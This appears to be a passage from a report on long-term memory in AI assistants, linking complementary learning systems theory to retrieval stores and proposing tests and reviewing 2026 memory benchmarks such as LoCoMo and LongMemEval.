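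People forget much less abruptly. In experiments from the 1950s, volunteers learned a list that paired nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then a second list that paired the same syllables with new adjectives. Afterward, they could still recall more than half of the first list. McCloskey and Cohen's network lost almost all of the first list before it got a single item on the second list right.

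A single artificial unit is enough to show the cause. Suppose it predicts whether a customer will dispute an invoice. Its input *x*₁ is 1 if the customer is in Lyon, and *x*₂ is 1 if the invoice is large; otherwise they are 0. The unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

An answer of 1 means a dispute and 0 means none. Training changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input, so a weight whose input is 0 doesn't change.

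Both weights start at 0. The firm sends a large invoice to Lyon, which is input (1, 1), and the customer disputes it, so the correct output is 1. Both inputs are active, so both weights rise together until each reaches 0.5 and their sum is 1.

Next, the firm sends a small invoice to Lyon, input (1, 0), and the customer pays without complaint. The correct output is 0, but the unit outputs 0.5. Training on this invoice alone changes the weights to (0, 0.5), lowering *w*₁ and leaving *w*₂ unchanged. The unit now gives the correct output for small invoices, but its output for the large one has fallen from 1 to 0.5, although the firm has learned nothing new about large invoices.

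Alternating between the two invoices fixes this. At (0, 0.5), the answer for the large invoice is 0.5 too low, so training adds 0.25 to each weight, giving (0.25, 0.75). Training on the small invoice then brings *w*₁ back to 0, leaving (0, 0.75). Another round gives (0, 0.875). Each round halves the remaining error, so the weights approach (0, 1), which gives the right answer for both invoices. These weights also match the real pattern in the two cases, where invoice size predicts a dispute and the customer's city doesn't.

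The damage came through *w*₁, which both invoices use. But sharing weights also allows a network to generalise. Because of *w*₁, the unit could make a prediction about small invoices to Lyon before it had been trained on one. If every kind of invoice had a separate weight, learning about one kind could neither damage nor add to the unit's knowledge of another. Many early remedies reduced the overlap between patterns, and McClelland and colleagues object that these remedies give up much of the generalisation.

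They show the same effect in Rumelhart's network using penguins, which are birds that swim but can't fly. When they trained the network on penguins alone, it learned about them quickly but began to treat other animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly. When they mixed the penguin facts in with the rest of the training material, learning took much longer but did hardly any damage to what the network already knew.

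Interference can be milder than the calculations suggest. French reports that a network that seems to have forgotten everything can sometimes relearn it very quickly, so some of the old knowledge must have survived in the weights. Later studies also found cases of deeper loss. In highly regular subjects, catastrophic interference disappeared when researchers first trained the network on a random sample of the material. That is encouraging for language models, which start with extensive pretraining, but the result comes from much smaller networks.

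### Replay

Mixing old examples with new ones prevents the damage, but an animal can't make past events happen again. According to the theory, the hippocampus supplies the old examples by reactivating stored episodes during rest and sleep. Each replay reactivates the corresponding patterns in the neocortex and slightly changes the connections there. After enough repetitions, the neocortex can support the memory without the hippocampus. This would explain why consolidation takes so long, and why patients like HM lose memories that had not yet been consolidated.

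The best evidence that replay happens comes from rats. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the animal is in a particular place, so researchers can follow its route by recording them. In experiments from the early 1990s, researchers recorded 50 to 100 cells at once. Cells that fired together while the rat explored also tended to fire together when it slept afterwards, but not when it had slept beforehand. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items*, a paper on learning from stored examples, notes that these patterns replay faster than they first occurred. Kumaran and colleagues put the speed-up at about 20 times, which would compress a ten-second run into half a second.

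In 1995 there was little direct evidence that replay reached the neocortex or did anything useful there. By 2016, researchers had found that bursts of replay coincide with changes in neocortical activity, and that rats consolidate memories significantly worse when experimenters disrupt the bursts. The second finding is stronger evidence because it comes from an intervention. Both findings come from rodents, so they don't establish how much of human consolidation works this way.

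Replay also seems to be selective. Rats replay routes to rewarding places more than others, and Kumaran and colleagues suggest that this lets a brain give rare but important events more weight than their frequency alone would give them. A child who has met many friendly dogs should still learn something lasting from one that attacks. The researchers also suggest that the same mechanism could go wrong in post-traumatic stress disorder, where a single terrible memory may keep reactivating until it dominates.

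### Revisions

The most serious challenge to this theory came from *Schemas and memory consolidation* (Tse et al., 2007). The researchers trained rats to connect six flavours with six places in an arena where food was buried. A rat that tasted banana in the start box, for example, had to dig at the banana spot. Learning the six pairs took weeks, but the rats then learned two new pairs after one exposure to each. Two days later, the researchers removed the hippocampus from some of the rats, and these rats still remembered the new pairs.

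Under the original theory, two days should have been far too short for the neocortex to take over. The difference was that the rats already had a schema, an organised body of knowledge into which the new pairs fitted. In an unfamiliar arena, even rats with an intact hippocampus showed no improvement after a single exposure. In *Schema-dependent gene activation and memory encoding in neocortex*, Tse, Takeuchi and colleagues later found that certain genes in part of the neocortex became strikingly more active when rats learned new pairs. Kumaran and colleagues read this as a sign that connections there were changing almost at once.

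In *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information*, McClelland (2013) tested whether Rumelhart's network would behave in the same way. Instead of the penguin, he taught it about a trout, which swims like other fish, or a cardinal, which flies like other birds. The network learned either one quickly, with little damage to what it already knew, even though he kept the learning rate the same. The 1995 simulations had used only a new fact that fit poorly with what the network knew. In the revised theory, how fast the neocortex can safely learn therefore depends on how well the new material fits what it already contains.

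The rats still needed a hippocampus to learn the new pairs, and two days left plenty of time for replay. McClelland also warns that his network, which was trained on facts about eight living things, is far too simple to capture what happens in a rat's brain.

Other findings blur the division by suggesting that the hippocampus also helps people learn structure. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* reviews studies in which people pick up relationships between events within minutes. The bookkeeper, for example, might hear in one call that Claire approves the Lyon customer's payments and in another that Claire is away until June. She can then infer that the payment will be late. Kumaran and colleagues propose that the hippocampus makes such inferences possible by keeping the memories separate but activating several of them together.

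Not every memory seems to leave the hippocampus. Some evidence suggests that people need it to recall the details of an event for as long as they remember those details. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* discusses rival accounts of consolidation that allow for this. Under one of them, multiple trace theory, the hippocampus makes another trace of a memory each time a person retrieves it.

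In 2023, Weinan Sun and colleagues proposed a reason why a brain might leave some memories in the hippocampus. In their model, a fast "notebook" replays stored examples to a slow "student". If the examples are predictable, more replay makes the student better at new cases. If they contain a lot of noise, the student eventually learns the noise and gets worse. They therefore suggest that the brain should consolidate a memory in the neocortex only as far as this helps it to generalise. The bookkeeper should learn that large invoices lead to disputes. She should also remember the dispute that arose because a lorry broke down near Dijon, but it should not change what she expects of the next invoice. This argument is about what a good learner should do, and it doesn't explain how a brain would tell the two kinds of memory apart.

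### From brain to assistant

In 2016, before assistants had memory features, Kumaran and colleagues compared the hippocampus with the separate memories that researchers were adding to experimental neural networks. The comparison extends naturally to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, where the retrieval store corresponds to the hippocampus, the background process that rewrites notes corresponds to replay, and the model's weights correspond to the neocortex.

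The retrieval store is the part of an AI assistant that most resembles the hippocampus. It can save a conversation after one exposure without disturbing what the model has already learned, keep Tuesday's call separate from Friday's, and find a whole episode from a partial cue. When both notes about Claire are in its context, the model can also make the inference about the late payment without any change to its weights.

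But a saved transcript contains the exact words, while the hippocampus holds a compressed pattern that is useful only together with the neocortex it came from. That creates a problem that Kumaran and colleagues list as unsolved. If the neocortex keeps changing, the hippocampus may have to update its old patterns so that they still lead to the right memories. Text largely avoids this problem, and a model released next year will be able to read this year's notes. (A search by meaning does have a version of it, because it relies on numbers that one particular model computed from the text. A developer who changes that model has to compute them again.)

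Like replay, dreaming runs between sessions, goes back over stored episodes and picks out what they have in common. But replay changes the slow learner, whereas the products' background processes write another piece of text, which the model has to read again in every session where it matters. The bookkeeper's experience eventually changes how she reads an invoice, whether or not she thinks of any earlier one.

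A model's weights acquire knowledge somewhat as the neocortex does. Pretraining changes them in many small steps in response to a mixture of examples, much as the theory requires, and produces general knowledge that mostly isn't tied to a particular time or place. But the neocortex keeps learning throughout life, while the weights normally stop changing when the company releases the model.

This makes the comparison with anterograde amnesia inexact. HM lost the fast store and kept the slow learner, so he could improve at mirror tracing without remembering that he had practised. An assistant with memory features has the opposite problem, because it can look up the record of every practice session but its slow learner has stopped. Hendrycks and colleagues' word "amnesia" best fits a model without memory features, since only such a model lacks both.

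The work on schemas also suggests what might happen if companies did train the weights on a firm's affairs. A pretrained model already knows a lot about business, so many facts about the firm would fit what it knows, as the trout did. On the revised theory, it should learn quickly and safely that a new customer in Lyon pays within 30 days. But a model could often have guessed such facts anyway. The facts most worth storing are the ones that don't fit, like the penguins. An example is the one client in Zurich who must never get an invoice in euros. Experiments on large language models are needed to find out whether they behave like Rumelhart's network in this respect.

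### Could a machine do without the division?

Kumaran and colleagues write that intelligent agents "must possess two learning systems". Their argument is strong for animals, which meet each event once, can't store it exactly and must keep using the same brain while they learn, but some of these limits don't apply to software.

When retraining a model, a developer can mix the original training data with new examples. The old examples are stored on disk, so nothing has to reconstruct them as the hippocampus does. The developer can also save a copy of the weights before training, test the model afterward, and restore the copy if the model has got worse. But companies seldom publish their full training data, so an outside firm that wants to train a model on its own records usually doesn't have the original examples.

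Software can also keep its episodes indefinitely. An assistant that reads and writes 50,000 tokens a day, 250 days a year, accumulates 12.5 million tokens annually. At about four characters per token, that is only about 50 megabytes of text. Since the store need never fill up or fade, the assistant doesn't have to move its contents into the weights. Supporters of notes and long context can fairly argue that this removes one reason for having a slow learner.

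An assistant still needs to generalise. The 12.5 million tokens may contain a pattern that appears only across hundreds of invoices, and a search for a few relevant passages may miss it. Finding the pattern requires reading widely, and the assistant must then keep it in a usable form. The slow learner does this in brains, and a background process might do it in an assistant by writing the pattern down, if text can express it.

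A network might also need less protection from interference as it learns more. Davidson (2020), in *Sequential Mastery of Multiple Visual Tasks*, trained a standard neural network on visual tasks one after another, without any special mechanism to prevent forgetting. As its expertise grew, it learned new tasks faster and forgot less of the old ones. This result agrees with the schema experiments and suggests that a single network could handle more of the learning than the theory originally allowed. But the tasks were visual and closely related, while an assistant may have to learn unrelated things in succession, such as French tax rules and then a customer's temperament.

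Even if interference were easy to control, companies would have reason to keep a separate store. Unlike a brain, which serves one person, a model's weights are shared by millions of people, and each person's remarks should affect only their own conversations. The bookkeeper's firm, for example, would not want a competitor's assistant to reveal which of the firm's customers dispute their invoices.

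## What a system would have to do to count as having long-term memory

To judge a release fairly, a forecaster has to choose the tests and a passing score for each before the release comes out. Six abilities cover most of what the three sides want from long-term memory: recall after a delay, updating, selective recall, consolidation, integration into skill, and keeping earlier abilities.

Testers should use the same model throughout, keep the questions private, and repeat each test with memory switched off. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also calls for people to do the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same tools. People should therefore have a notebook if the assistant keeps notes.

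A run with perfect memory is useful too. *AMemGym* (2026), a test built on long conversations, also gives the assistant the correct facts about the user along with each question. The resulting score is the most that better memory could achieve, and the memory score is

(actual score − score from guessing) / (score with perfect memory − score from guessing)

If guessing scores 25%, the assistant scores 70%, and the same assistant with perfect memory would score 85%, the memory score is (70 − 25)/(85 − 25), or 0.75. Better memory can't raise accuracy above 85%, because the assistant gets the other 15% of questions wrong even when it is given the facts.

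### Recall, updating and selection

To test recall, the tester mentions a fact once, gives the assistant other work, and asks about the fact later. The score is the share of correct answers after, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 intervening sessions. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a benchmark for assistants, normally excludes facts that came up just before the task, since using them doesn't require long-term memory.

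The test also needs to limit how much an assistant can read, or it could pass by rereading everything. With a limit of 25,000 tokens per answer, it could read only 0.2% of a year's record of 12.5 million tokens. But limiting only reading favours memory stored in the weights, which the model doesn't have to read. It would be fairer to limit total compute, including the compute used to write notes or train weights, and to report scores at several limits.

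The measure of updating is the share of answers that use the current fact. If the bookkeeper's firm switches from euros to dollars in May, a June invoice should be in dollars. Changes that nobody announces are harder. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes a test called STALE, in which the assistant has to infer the changes. For example, if the bookkeeper mentions the view from her new flat, the assistant should stop using her old address. Testers should also include facts that haven't changed, to catch an assistant that discards old information too readily.

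Anyone defining this milestone also has to decide how to treat questions about the past. An assistant that overwrites "euros" with "dollars" when a firm switches currencies will get the June invoice right but can't say which currency the firm used in March. Burnell and colleagues list forgetting outdated information as an ability, but an accountant would probably want to keep that information.

A test of selective recall needs pairs of requests, one where a stored fact should affect the answer and one where it shouldn't. As *PairPref* (2026) points out, a preference can match a request's topic and still be irrelevant. A vegetarian who asks for dinner ideas wants vegetarian dishes, but may want a steak recipe when cooking for her father. The score is the share of relevant requests where the assistant uses the fact, minus the share of irrelevant ones where it does. An assistant that always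 uses the fact scores zero, as does one that never uses it. One that uses it in 90% of relevant cases and 20% of irrelevant ones scores 70 points. *PersistBench* (2026) also grades how badly an unwanted memory affects the answer, from adding a stray remark to ruining it.

Some of the relevant facts should not resemble the request. *Keep It InMind* (2026) gives the example of a user with a cat who asks about lilies, which are poisonous to cats. A search may miss the note about the cat because it doesn't resemble the question. Searching for "what about this user could make lilies dangerous?" also finds nothing, because no stored fact resembles that query.

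### Patterns that no single session states

To test consolidation, the tester spreads a pattern over many sessions without ever stating it. For example, the Lyon customer might dispute most invoices that arrive in the last week of a month. The tester then deletes the transcripts and asks the assistant to state the pattern and predict which new invoices the customer will dispute. The assistant can pass by consolidating in text or in its weights, but its notes need a size limit so that it can't just copy the transcripts into them.

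The measure is how much of its predictive accuracy above guessing the assistant keeps without the transcripts. Suppose guessing gets 50% of the predictions right, and the assistant gets 80% with the transcripts and 74% without them. It has kept 24 of the 30 points it gained from experience, or 80%.

The sessions should also contain coincidences, such as three disputes that happen to fall on a Tuesday, and the assistant should lose points for reporting them as patterns. AI agents can generalize from too little evidence. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of text games for AI agents, describes an agent that tried one combination of ingredients, failed, and wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked.

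### Getting better at new tasks

An assistant can recall a rule without being able to apply it. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) found that a deliberately simple retrieval system matched published memory systems on three recall benchmarks, and that the systems differed clearly only when agents had to act on what they had stored.

A test of skill can compare the assistant with a human newcomer. Both do a series of tasks of one kind, each task new, with the same feedback. The skill-gain ratio is

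(assistant's error rate at the start − at the end) / (newcomer's error rate at the start − at the end)

In an invented example, a new employee's error rate falls from 40% to 10% over 50 tasks, while an assistant's falls from 30% to 24%. The assistant's rate drops 6 percentage points and the employee's drops 30, so the assistant improves a fifth as much, a ratio of 0.2.

The ratio can mislead because a system that starts with fewer errors has less room to improve. This assistant could reach a ratio of 1 only by making no errors. Another assistant whose error rate fell from 12% to 6% would also have a ratio of 0.2, even though it had halved its errors and now made fewer than the employee. A new model could even get a lower ratio than its predecessor because it knew more on the first day.

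Testers should therefore report the starting and final error rates along with the ratio. They can also report the share of initial errors that each learner removed, which is 75% for the employee, 20% for the first assistant and 50% for the second. The share is still an imperfect measure, because the last few errors may be the hardest to remove or may come from invoices that nobody could read.

Another remedy is to use tasks with rules that nobody could know in advance. Li and colleagues wrote 20 such games, including one in which stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard doesn't. Players get five or ten attempts at each game. Li and colleagues measure improvement with Learning Gain, the average score on the last two or three attempts minus the average on the first two or three, and Learning Slope, the slope of a straight line fitted to all the scores. They report both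 separately from the best and average scores, and the model with the highest scores wasn't the one that improved most. However, games with made-up rules are less like a job such as accounting, where a newcomer builds on what she already knows.

The ratio also depends on which newcomers are chosen. Between 21 and 30 students played each of Li and colleagues' games, and the human Learning Gain was 21.6 points for the top player in each game but 17.1 for the top five. A typical new hire is a better standard for a job than the best of 30.

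Small tests are unreliable. If each of the first assistant's error rates came from 50 tasks, chance would typically shift the difference between them by about nine points, more than the six-point gain. With 1,000 tasks for each rate, the shift would fall to about two points. Testers can run many copies of an assistant from the same starting point, but they would have to hire several newcomers.

The tasks must be new because an assistant could otherwise repeat old answers. Li and colleagues compare games that stay the same with versions that change the characters or layout but keep the underlying rule. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses more realistic work. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five different assignments from one professional role, with later assignments building on earlier ones. In the main version, an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and any it doesn't reach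 count as failures. A capable agent that learns nothing could therefore finish more assignments than a weaker one that learns a lot. This is another reason to repeat the test with memory switched off.

### Keeping earlier abilities

*Continual Learning Exam* defines continual learning to include keeping useful earlier abilities. To measure this, testers can give the assistant the same older tasks before and after the test period and record the largest drop in score on any of them. An average could hide a large drop in one ability, such as French, if scores on other tasks rose slightly.

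The test set should include things the assistant learned on the job, for example by checking whether it still knows the first customer's requirements after learning the tenth's. Memory should stay on in both rounds of testing, because a misleading note can make a model's work worse even when fixed weights protect it from catastrophic interference. It is reasonable to allow a small drop in performance, as we would for people.

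### An earlier pair of criteria

*Towards Life Span Cognitive Systems* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for a system that learns throughout its existence. The first, "abstraction and experience merging", means extracting what matters from new experiences, combining it with older memories and resolving conflicts between them, which covers consolidation and updating. The second, "long-term retention and accurate recalling", covers recall after a delay.

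They expect merging experiences to produce new skills but don't propose a way to measure those skills. They want the system to filter out redundant information before storing it, but selective recall also means leaving out stored information that doesn't fit the request. They discuss catastrophic forgetting as a weakness of training the weights, not as a separate test.

Wang and colleagues compare methods by storage complexity, which is how much space a system needs outside the model's weights as its experience grows. Methods that store experience in the weights need no additional space. A compressed memory grows more slowly than the experience or stays the same size, while searchable transcripts and full context grow in proportion to it. But text takes up so little space that storage is rarely the problem.

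Wang and colleagues' ratings for writing and reading are more useful. On a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 is the most efficient, storing memories in the model's weights gets 1 for writing and 4 for reading, while keeping the full history in context gets 4 for writing and 1 for reading. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they illustrate why a fair limit on the resources a system uses has to cover both writing and reading. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single method can meet both of their requirements, and they propose a system that combines methods.

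### What each view requires

Supporters of the three views haven't agreed to these tests, so the entries below are inferences from their arguments. The last row adds a stricter condition, which some sceptics seem to require.

| Test | Memory is still missing | Notes, retrieval and long context are enough | Memory is arriving by degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall after a delay | Necessary | Necessary | Some lasting effect is necessary |
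| Updating | Necessary | Necessary | A matter of degree |
| Selective recall | Necessary, especially for Hassabis | Necessary | A matter of degree |
| Consolidation | Necessary | Necessary once the record outgrows the context window; text is enough | A matter of degree, in text or weights |
| Skill on new tasks | Necessary for Patel; almost absent from the test by Hendrycks and colleagues | Necessary, though new models may supply part of it | A matter of degree |
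| Keeping earlier abilities | Necessary | Necessary | A matter of degree |
| Passing without notes or retrieval | Apparently necessary for Hendrycks and colleagues; not for Patel | Not necessary | Not necessary |

### Does it matter where the memory is kept?

Burnell and colleagues would give the same score to two assistants that do equally well on all six tests, even if one keeps what it has learned in notes and the other in its weights. They want to measure how well a system keeps track of information, whatever the mechanism, and to test the whole system with its built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and a score for the model alone wouldn't represent the product that people use.

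Tools can spoil a memory test. If an assistant looks up a historical event on the internet, the test measures its ability to search instead of its memory. One solution is to count only records of the assistant's own experience as memory, which would include its notes from last month but exclude web pages.

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* that it matters where a memory is stored. A diary helps only when its owner consults it, while a lesson she has absorbed is always available. They propose testing agents without the relevant note or transcript. An assistant with fixed weights would then do no better than on its first day.

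They also argue that notes can put a system at a disadvantage on new combinations of familiar ideas. If a job involves *k* concepts that combine in pairs, there are *N* = *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose the store holds worked examples of *n* pairs, which the model gets right, and that on all other pairs its accuracy is at most *a*, even with examples in its context. Its overall accuracy is then at most

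*n*/*N* + (1 − *n*/*N*)*a*

With 40 concepts there are 780 pairs. If *a* is 0.6 and the target is 90%, the store needs at least 585 examples, or three quarters of all pairs. A model that learned the rule for combining concepts in its weights might need far fewer.

The argument depends on the value of *a*. If the model can work out the rule from a few examples in the context window, *a* can reach 0.9 and the disadvantage disappears. Xu and colleagues accept this, and they haven't tested their claim on a leading model with equal computing on both sides. They propose comparing four versions of one model: one that retrieves past episodes, one that retrieves written rules, one that trains its weights, and one that combines retrieval with training. All four would get the same examples and resources, then be tested on combinations they haven't seen. If a version with fixed weights consistently matched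 the versions that train their weights, Xu and colleagues would give up their claim about performance in that field.

That comparison is neutral about where memory is stored, because either side could win. Withholding the notes is not neutral, because an assistant that had learned through a LoRA adapter would also lose that learning if someone removed the adapter. The result would show where each assistant keeps its memory, which the testers already knew. The rule against external tools in Hendrycks and colleagues' test has the same problem if it also excludes the assistant's own notes.

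The six tests are neutral between memory in text and memory in weights, as long as the cost limit includes training and the consolidation test leaves the notes in place. Some tests should still be easier for one kind than the other. Updating should be easier in text, where changing a currency takes one edit. The question about lilies should be easier for a model that stores the fact about the cat in its weights, since it doesn't need to search for it. A forecaster who cares about what assistants can do has no reason to require either location, but may still expect one to work better. The evidence won't necessarily favour the weights. In *Externalise the Memory* (2026), a pre-registered study, an agent kept the benefit of its memories when it could retrieve them from a fixed store, but lost it when the researchers tried to train them into the weights.

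## Can assistants recall the right thing at the right time?

An assistant that keeps its memory in text has to find the right passage before using it. Recall, updating and selective recall all depend on that search, and most benchmarks for assistants' memory focus on these three abilities.

### How a search finds a passage

*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately simple retrieval system, which makes the usual steps easy to follow. The software first splits the saved conversations into 256-token pieces, each overlapping the next by 32 tokens so that a sentence at a boundary is less likely to be cut in two. A small network called an embedding model then turns each piece into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

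When the user asks a question, the embedding model turns it into a vector **q** as well. The software compares **q** with the vector **p** of each stored piece by their cosine similarity:

cos(**q**, **p**) = (*q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*p*ₙ) / (|**q**| |**p**|)

Here |**q**| is the length of the vector, the square root of *q*₁² + *q*₂² + … + *q*ₙ². The result is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

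Bao and colleagues fetch the 128 closest pieces. A second network then processes each piece together with the question and scores the piece's relevance, a step called reranking. The 15 highest-scoring pieces go into the context window with the question, and the language model writes its answer from them.

Suppose the bookkeeper asks, "Which currency do our invoices go out in?", and the question's vector is (6, 3, 2). Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers or more, but three invented numbers are enough to show what can go wrong. The store holds three remarks.

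| Remark | Vector | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: "Our invoices always go out in euros." | (6, 2, 3) | (36 + 6 + 6)/49 | 0.98 |
| April: "Lyon's invoices go out on the first Friday." | (3, 6, 2) | (18 + 18 + 4)/49 | 0.82 |
| May: "The bank closed the euro account, so bill everyone in dollars." | (2, 3, 6) | (12 + 9 + 12)/49 | 0.67 |

All four vectors have length 7, so each sum is divided by 49. If the software fetches the two highest-scoring remarks, the model receives the remarks from March and April and answers "euros". The March remark comes first because it is worded almost like the question, and nothing in the formula represents time. Fetching three would solve the problem here, but after a year of conversations, dozens of remarks about invoices might score higher than the one from May.

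*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often search returns an outdated fact. The test stored every version of 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. Search by cosine similarity ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of the questions. Choosing the newer of the two closest passages raised the share of questions with a current version first from 46.4% to 92.5%. But every statement in that test gave the person's full name. When later statements used a short form, as people do in conversation ("Ebrard" after "Marcelo Ebrard"), the same method put a current version first for only 73.7% of questions.

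An outdated version of a statement can also reduce accuracy when it ranks below the current one. Murshed compared two memory stores that always ranked the same statement first. One kept outdated versions, while the other overwrote them. When the passages had no dates, the two models he tested were 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points less accurate with the store that kept outdated versions.

### How researchers measure recall

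LoCoMo, one of the most widely used benchmarks, consists of ten conversations between two named speakers who talk about their lives. Each has about 600 turns and 16,000 tokens, spread over as many as 32 sessions. Researchers normally use 1,540 of its 1,986 questions. Most of these can be answered from a single passage, while others require combining several passages, require working out dates, or are more open-ended.

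They leave out the other 446 questions, which test whether a system declines to answer. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) reports that 444 of these have no reference answer. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) adds that the scoring gives credit for replying that no information is available, so failing to remember the conversation can raise a system's score.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LongMemEval*, came closer to the work of an assistant. Their 500 questions follow conversations between a user and an assistant, and test five abilities:

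- Information extraction is recalling a detail that the user or the assistant mentioned.
- Multi-session reasoning is combining details from several sessions.
- Temporal reasoning covers dates, durations and the order of events.
- Knowledge updates require the latest version of something that has changed.
- Abstention is saying "I don't know" when the history doesn't contain the answer.

The user in the benchmark often reveals facts indirectly, for example by asking about car insurance without saying they have bought a car. The shorter version has about 115,000 tokens of history per question, and the longer one has about 1.5 million tokens across 500 sessions.

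The first scores, now outdated, date from August 2024, when testers typed short histories into ChatGPT by hand and asked 97 of the questions in a new session. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, got 57.7% right, compared with 91.8% for GPT-4o when it could read the whole history. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chats went on.

MemoryAgentBench draws 2,071 questions from 14 sources. Besides retrieval, it tests whether a system can learn a task from examples in its history, understand a long text as a whole, and resolve conflicts between statements.

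On LongMemEval, another language model grades the answers, and Wu and colleagues found that it agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. Researchers can also test the search separately with Recall@*k*, usually the share of the necessary passages that appear among the first *k* results. If an answer needs three passages and the first five results include two of them, Recall@5 is 2/3. Even when Wu and colleagues supplied exactly the right sessions, GPT-4o scored up to ten points lower if the sessions were presented poorly.

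### RecMem and LycheeMemory V2

Many memory systems call a language model after every exchange to extract facts and update the store, which becomes expensive as conversations grow. Two systems from 2026 reduce this cost by updating the store less often.

*RecMem* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that a memory should consolidate what recurs, which comes partly from complementary learning systems theory. RecMem saves every exchange word for word, along with its vector, without calling a language model. When a new exchange arrives, RecMem counts the stored exchanges whose similarity to it is at least 0.7. If it finds five, a language model writes an account of how the topic developed. The model then rereads the original exchanges and saves, as separate facts, details that the account left out. All of this consolidation happens in text.

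At the bookkeeper's firm, repeated conversations about late payments from Lyon would produce such an account. A single remark about the client in Zurich would not, but it would stay in the store, where a search may find it. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their design helps less with a rare but critical instruction than with a topic that keeps coming up.

Using GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, RecMem scored 81.1% on LoCoMo and 76.8% on the shorter LongMemEval, compared with 62.9% and 71.2% for Mem0, a widely used memory system. Mem0 also used nearly eight times as many tokens as RecMem to build its memory on LoCoMo. The original wording was the most valuable part of RecMem's store. Removing it lowered the LoCoMo score to 51.9%, while removing the accounts of recurring topics lowered it only to 79.9%.

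LycheeMemory V2 stores conversations by topic segment. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LYCHEEMEMORY V2*, compare the vector **e** of each new exchange with **c**, the average vector of the current segment, and with **h**, the vector of the exchange just before it:

surprise = 1 − max(cos(**e**, **c**), cos(**e**, **h**))

A high value suggests that the subject has changed. The software combines this value with the segment's length and how much the new exchange would weaken the segment's unity to decide whether to start a new segment. Segments on LoCoMo average 5.8 turns.

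One call to a language model turns each finished segment into records that make sense without the conversation around them. For example, "He'll pay next Friday" becomes a statement with the customer's name and the date, plus a link to the original words. When a question arrives, the model plans several searches, for instance by person, topic or date, and the software merges the results.

LycheeMemory scored 89.2% on LoCoMo and 92.2% on the shorter LongMemEval, also with GPT-4.1-mini. Replacing the topic boundaries with fixed windows cut the LoCoMo score to 82.4%. Removing the steps that merge, rerank and diversify the search results caused the largest drop, to 66.6%. This agrees with *EvalMem* (2026), which traced errors in seven other memory systems to retrieval more often than to any other stage.

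Both systems look less impressive when compared with good plain retrieval. In the RecMem and LycheeMemory comparisons, plain retrieval scored 54.4% on LoCoMo. Bao and colleagues' version scored 93.7% with the same language model, higher than both systems. On LongMemEval, it scored 87.5%, between the two. They reviewed 14 earlier works and found that several had tested plain retrieval with overly large chunks of text, too few results or no reranking.

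Adding more processing made their own system worse. Its score on MemoryAgentBench fell from 48.3% to 28.7% when a model first broke the history into short facts. Comparisons between papers are rough because set-ups vary, but a developer who claims that an elaborate memory improves recall should at least have to show that it beats a well-built search.

### What the high scores are worth

The table lists some of the highest scores that developers and researchers reported in 2026. The figures come from different set-ups.

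| Benchmark | Tokens of history per question | High score in 2026 | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | About 16,000 | 93.7% | Plain retrieval with reranking |
| LongMemEval | About 115,000 in the shorter version | 95.6% | Agent Zero Memory |
| MemoryAgentBench | Varies by source | 53.4% | Plain retrieval with reranking |
| BEAM, one-million-token version | About 1,000,000 | 62% | Mem0 |

The LongMemEval result comes from *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which also reports 93.6% on LoCoMo and calls both benchmarks nearly saturated. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (2026) mentions a claim that a system from the company Supermemory scored about 99% on LongMemEval, but *Agent Zero Memory* lists a Supermemory system at 85.2%.

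LoCoMo can no longer separate the best systems. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) cites an estimate that about 6.4% of LoCoMo's reference answers are wrong. A system that answered every question correctly would then score about 93.6%, unless the grader was lenient, and the leading systems already score about that much. Small differences on LongMemEval are similarly hard to interpret. Bao and colleagues' system leads the next one in their comparison by 0.13 points, which is less than one question in 500.

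Scores for a single product also vary widely. Mem0 got 71.2% on LongMemEval in Dai and colleagues' tests and 47.2% in *ZenBrain* (2026), while *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* gives 93.4% for a new version from April 2026. The tests used different versions, language models and graders, and testing errors can also distort results. Because of a faulty reset in *ZenBrain*'s original comparison, 89.8% of the facts retrieved for Mem0 came from other questions' histories. After the fix, the three systems with reported scores were within 1.2 points of each other.

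A memory system's score depends partly on the language model it uses. LycheeMemory dropped from 92.2% to 78.8% on LongMemEval when Li and colleagues switched to the older GPT-4o-mini. *Agent Zero Memory* reports a spread of only 3.4 points across eight models. A weak model can probably limit a good memory system, while differences between strong models matter less on questions this easy.

The histories are also short for a test of long-term memory. At 50,000 tokens per working day, a LoCoMo conversation would cover about a third of a day, and a history in the shorter version of LongMemEval would cover just over two days. GPT-4.1-mini scored 84.2% on LoCoMo by reading the whole conversation, which was higher than RecMem's score.

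*Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) introduced BEAM, which uses much longer conversations and tests ten abilities, including putting events in order and resolving contradictions. Mem0 scored 62% on BEAM, compared with the 93.4% reported for LongMemEval, which suggests that recall gets considerably harder as the conversation history grows.

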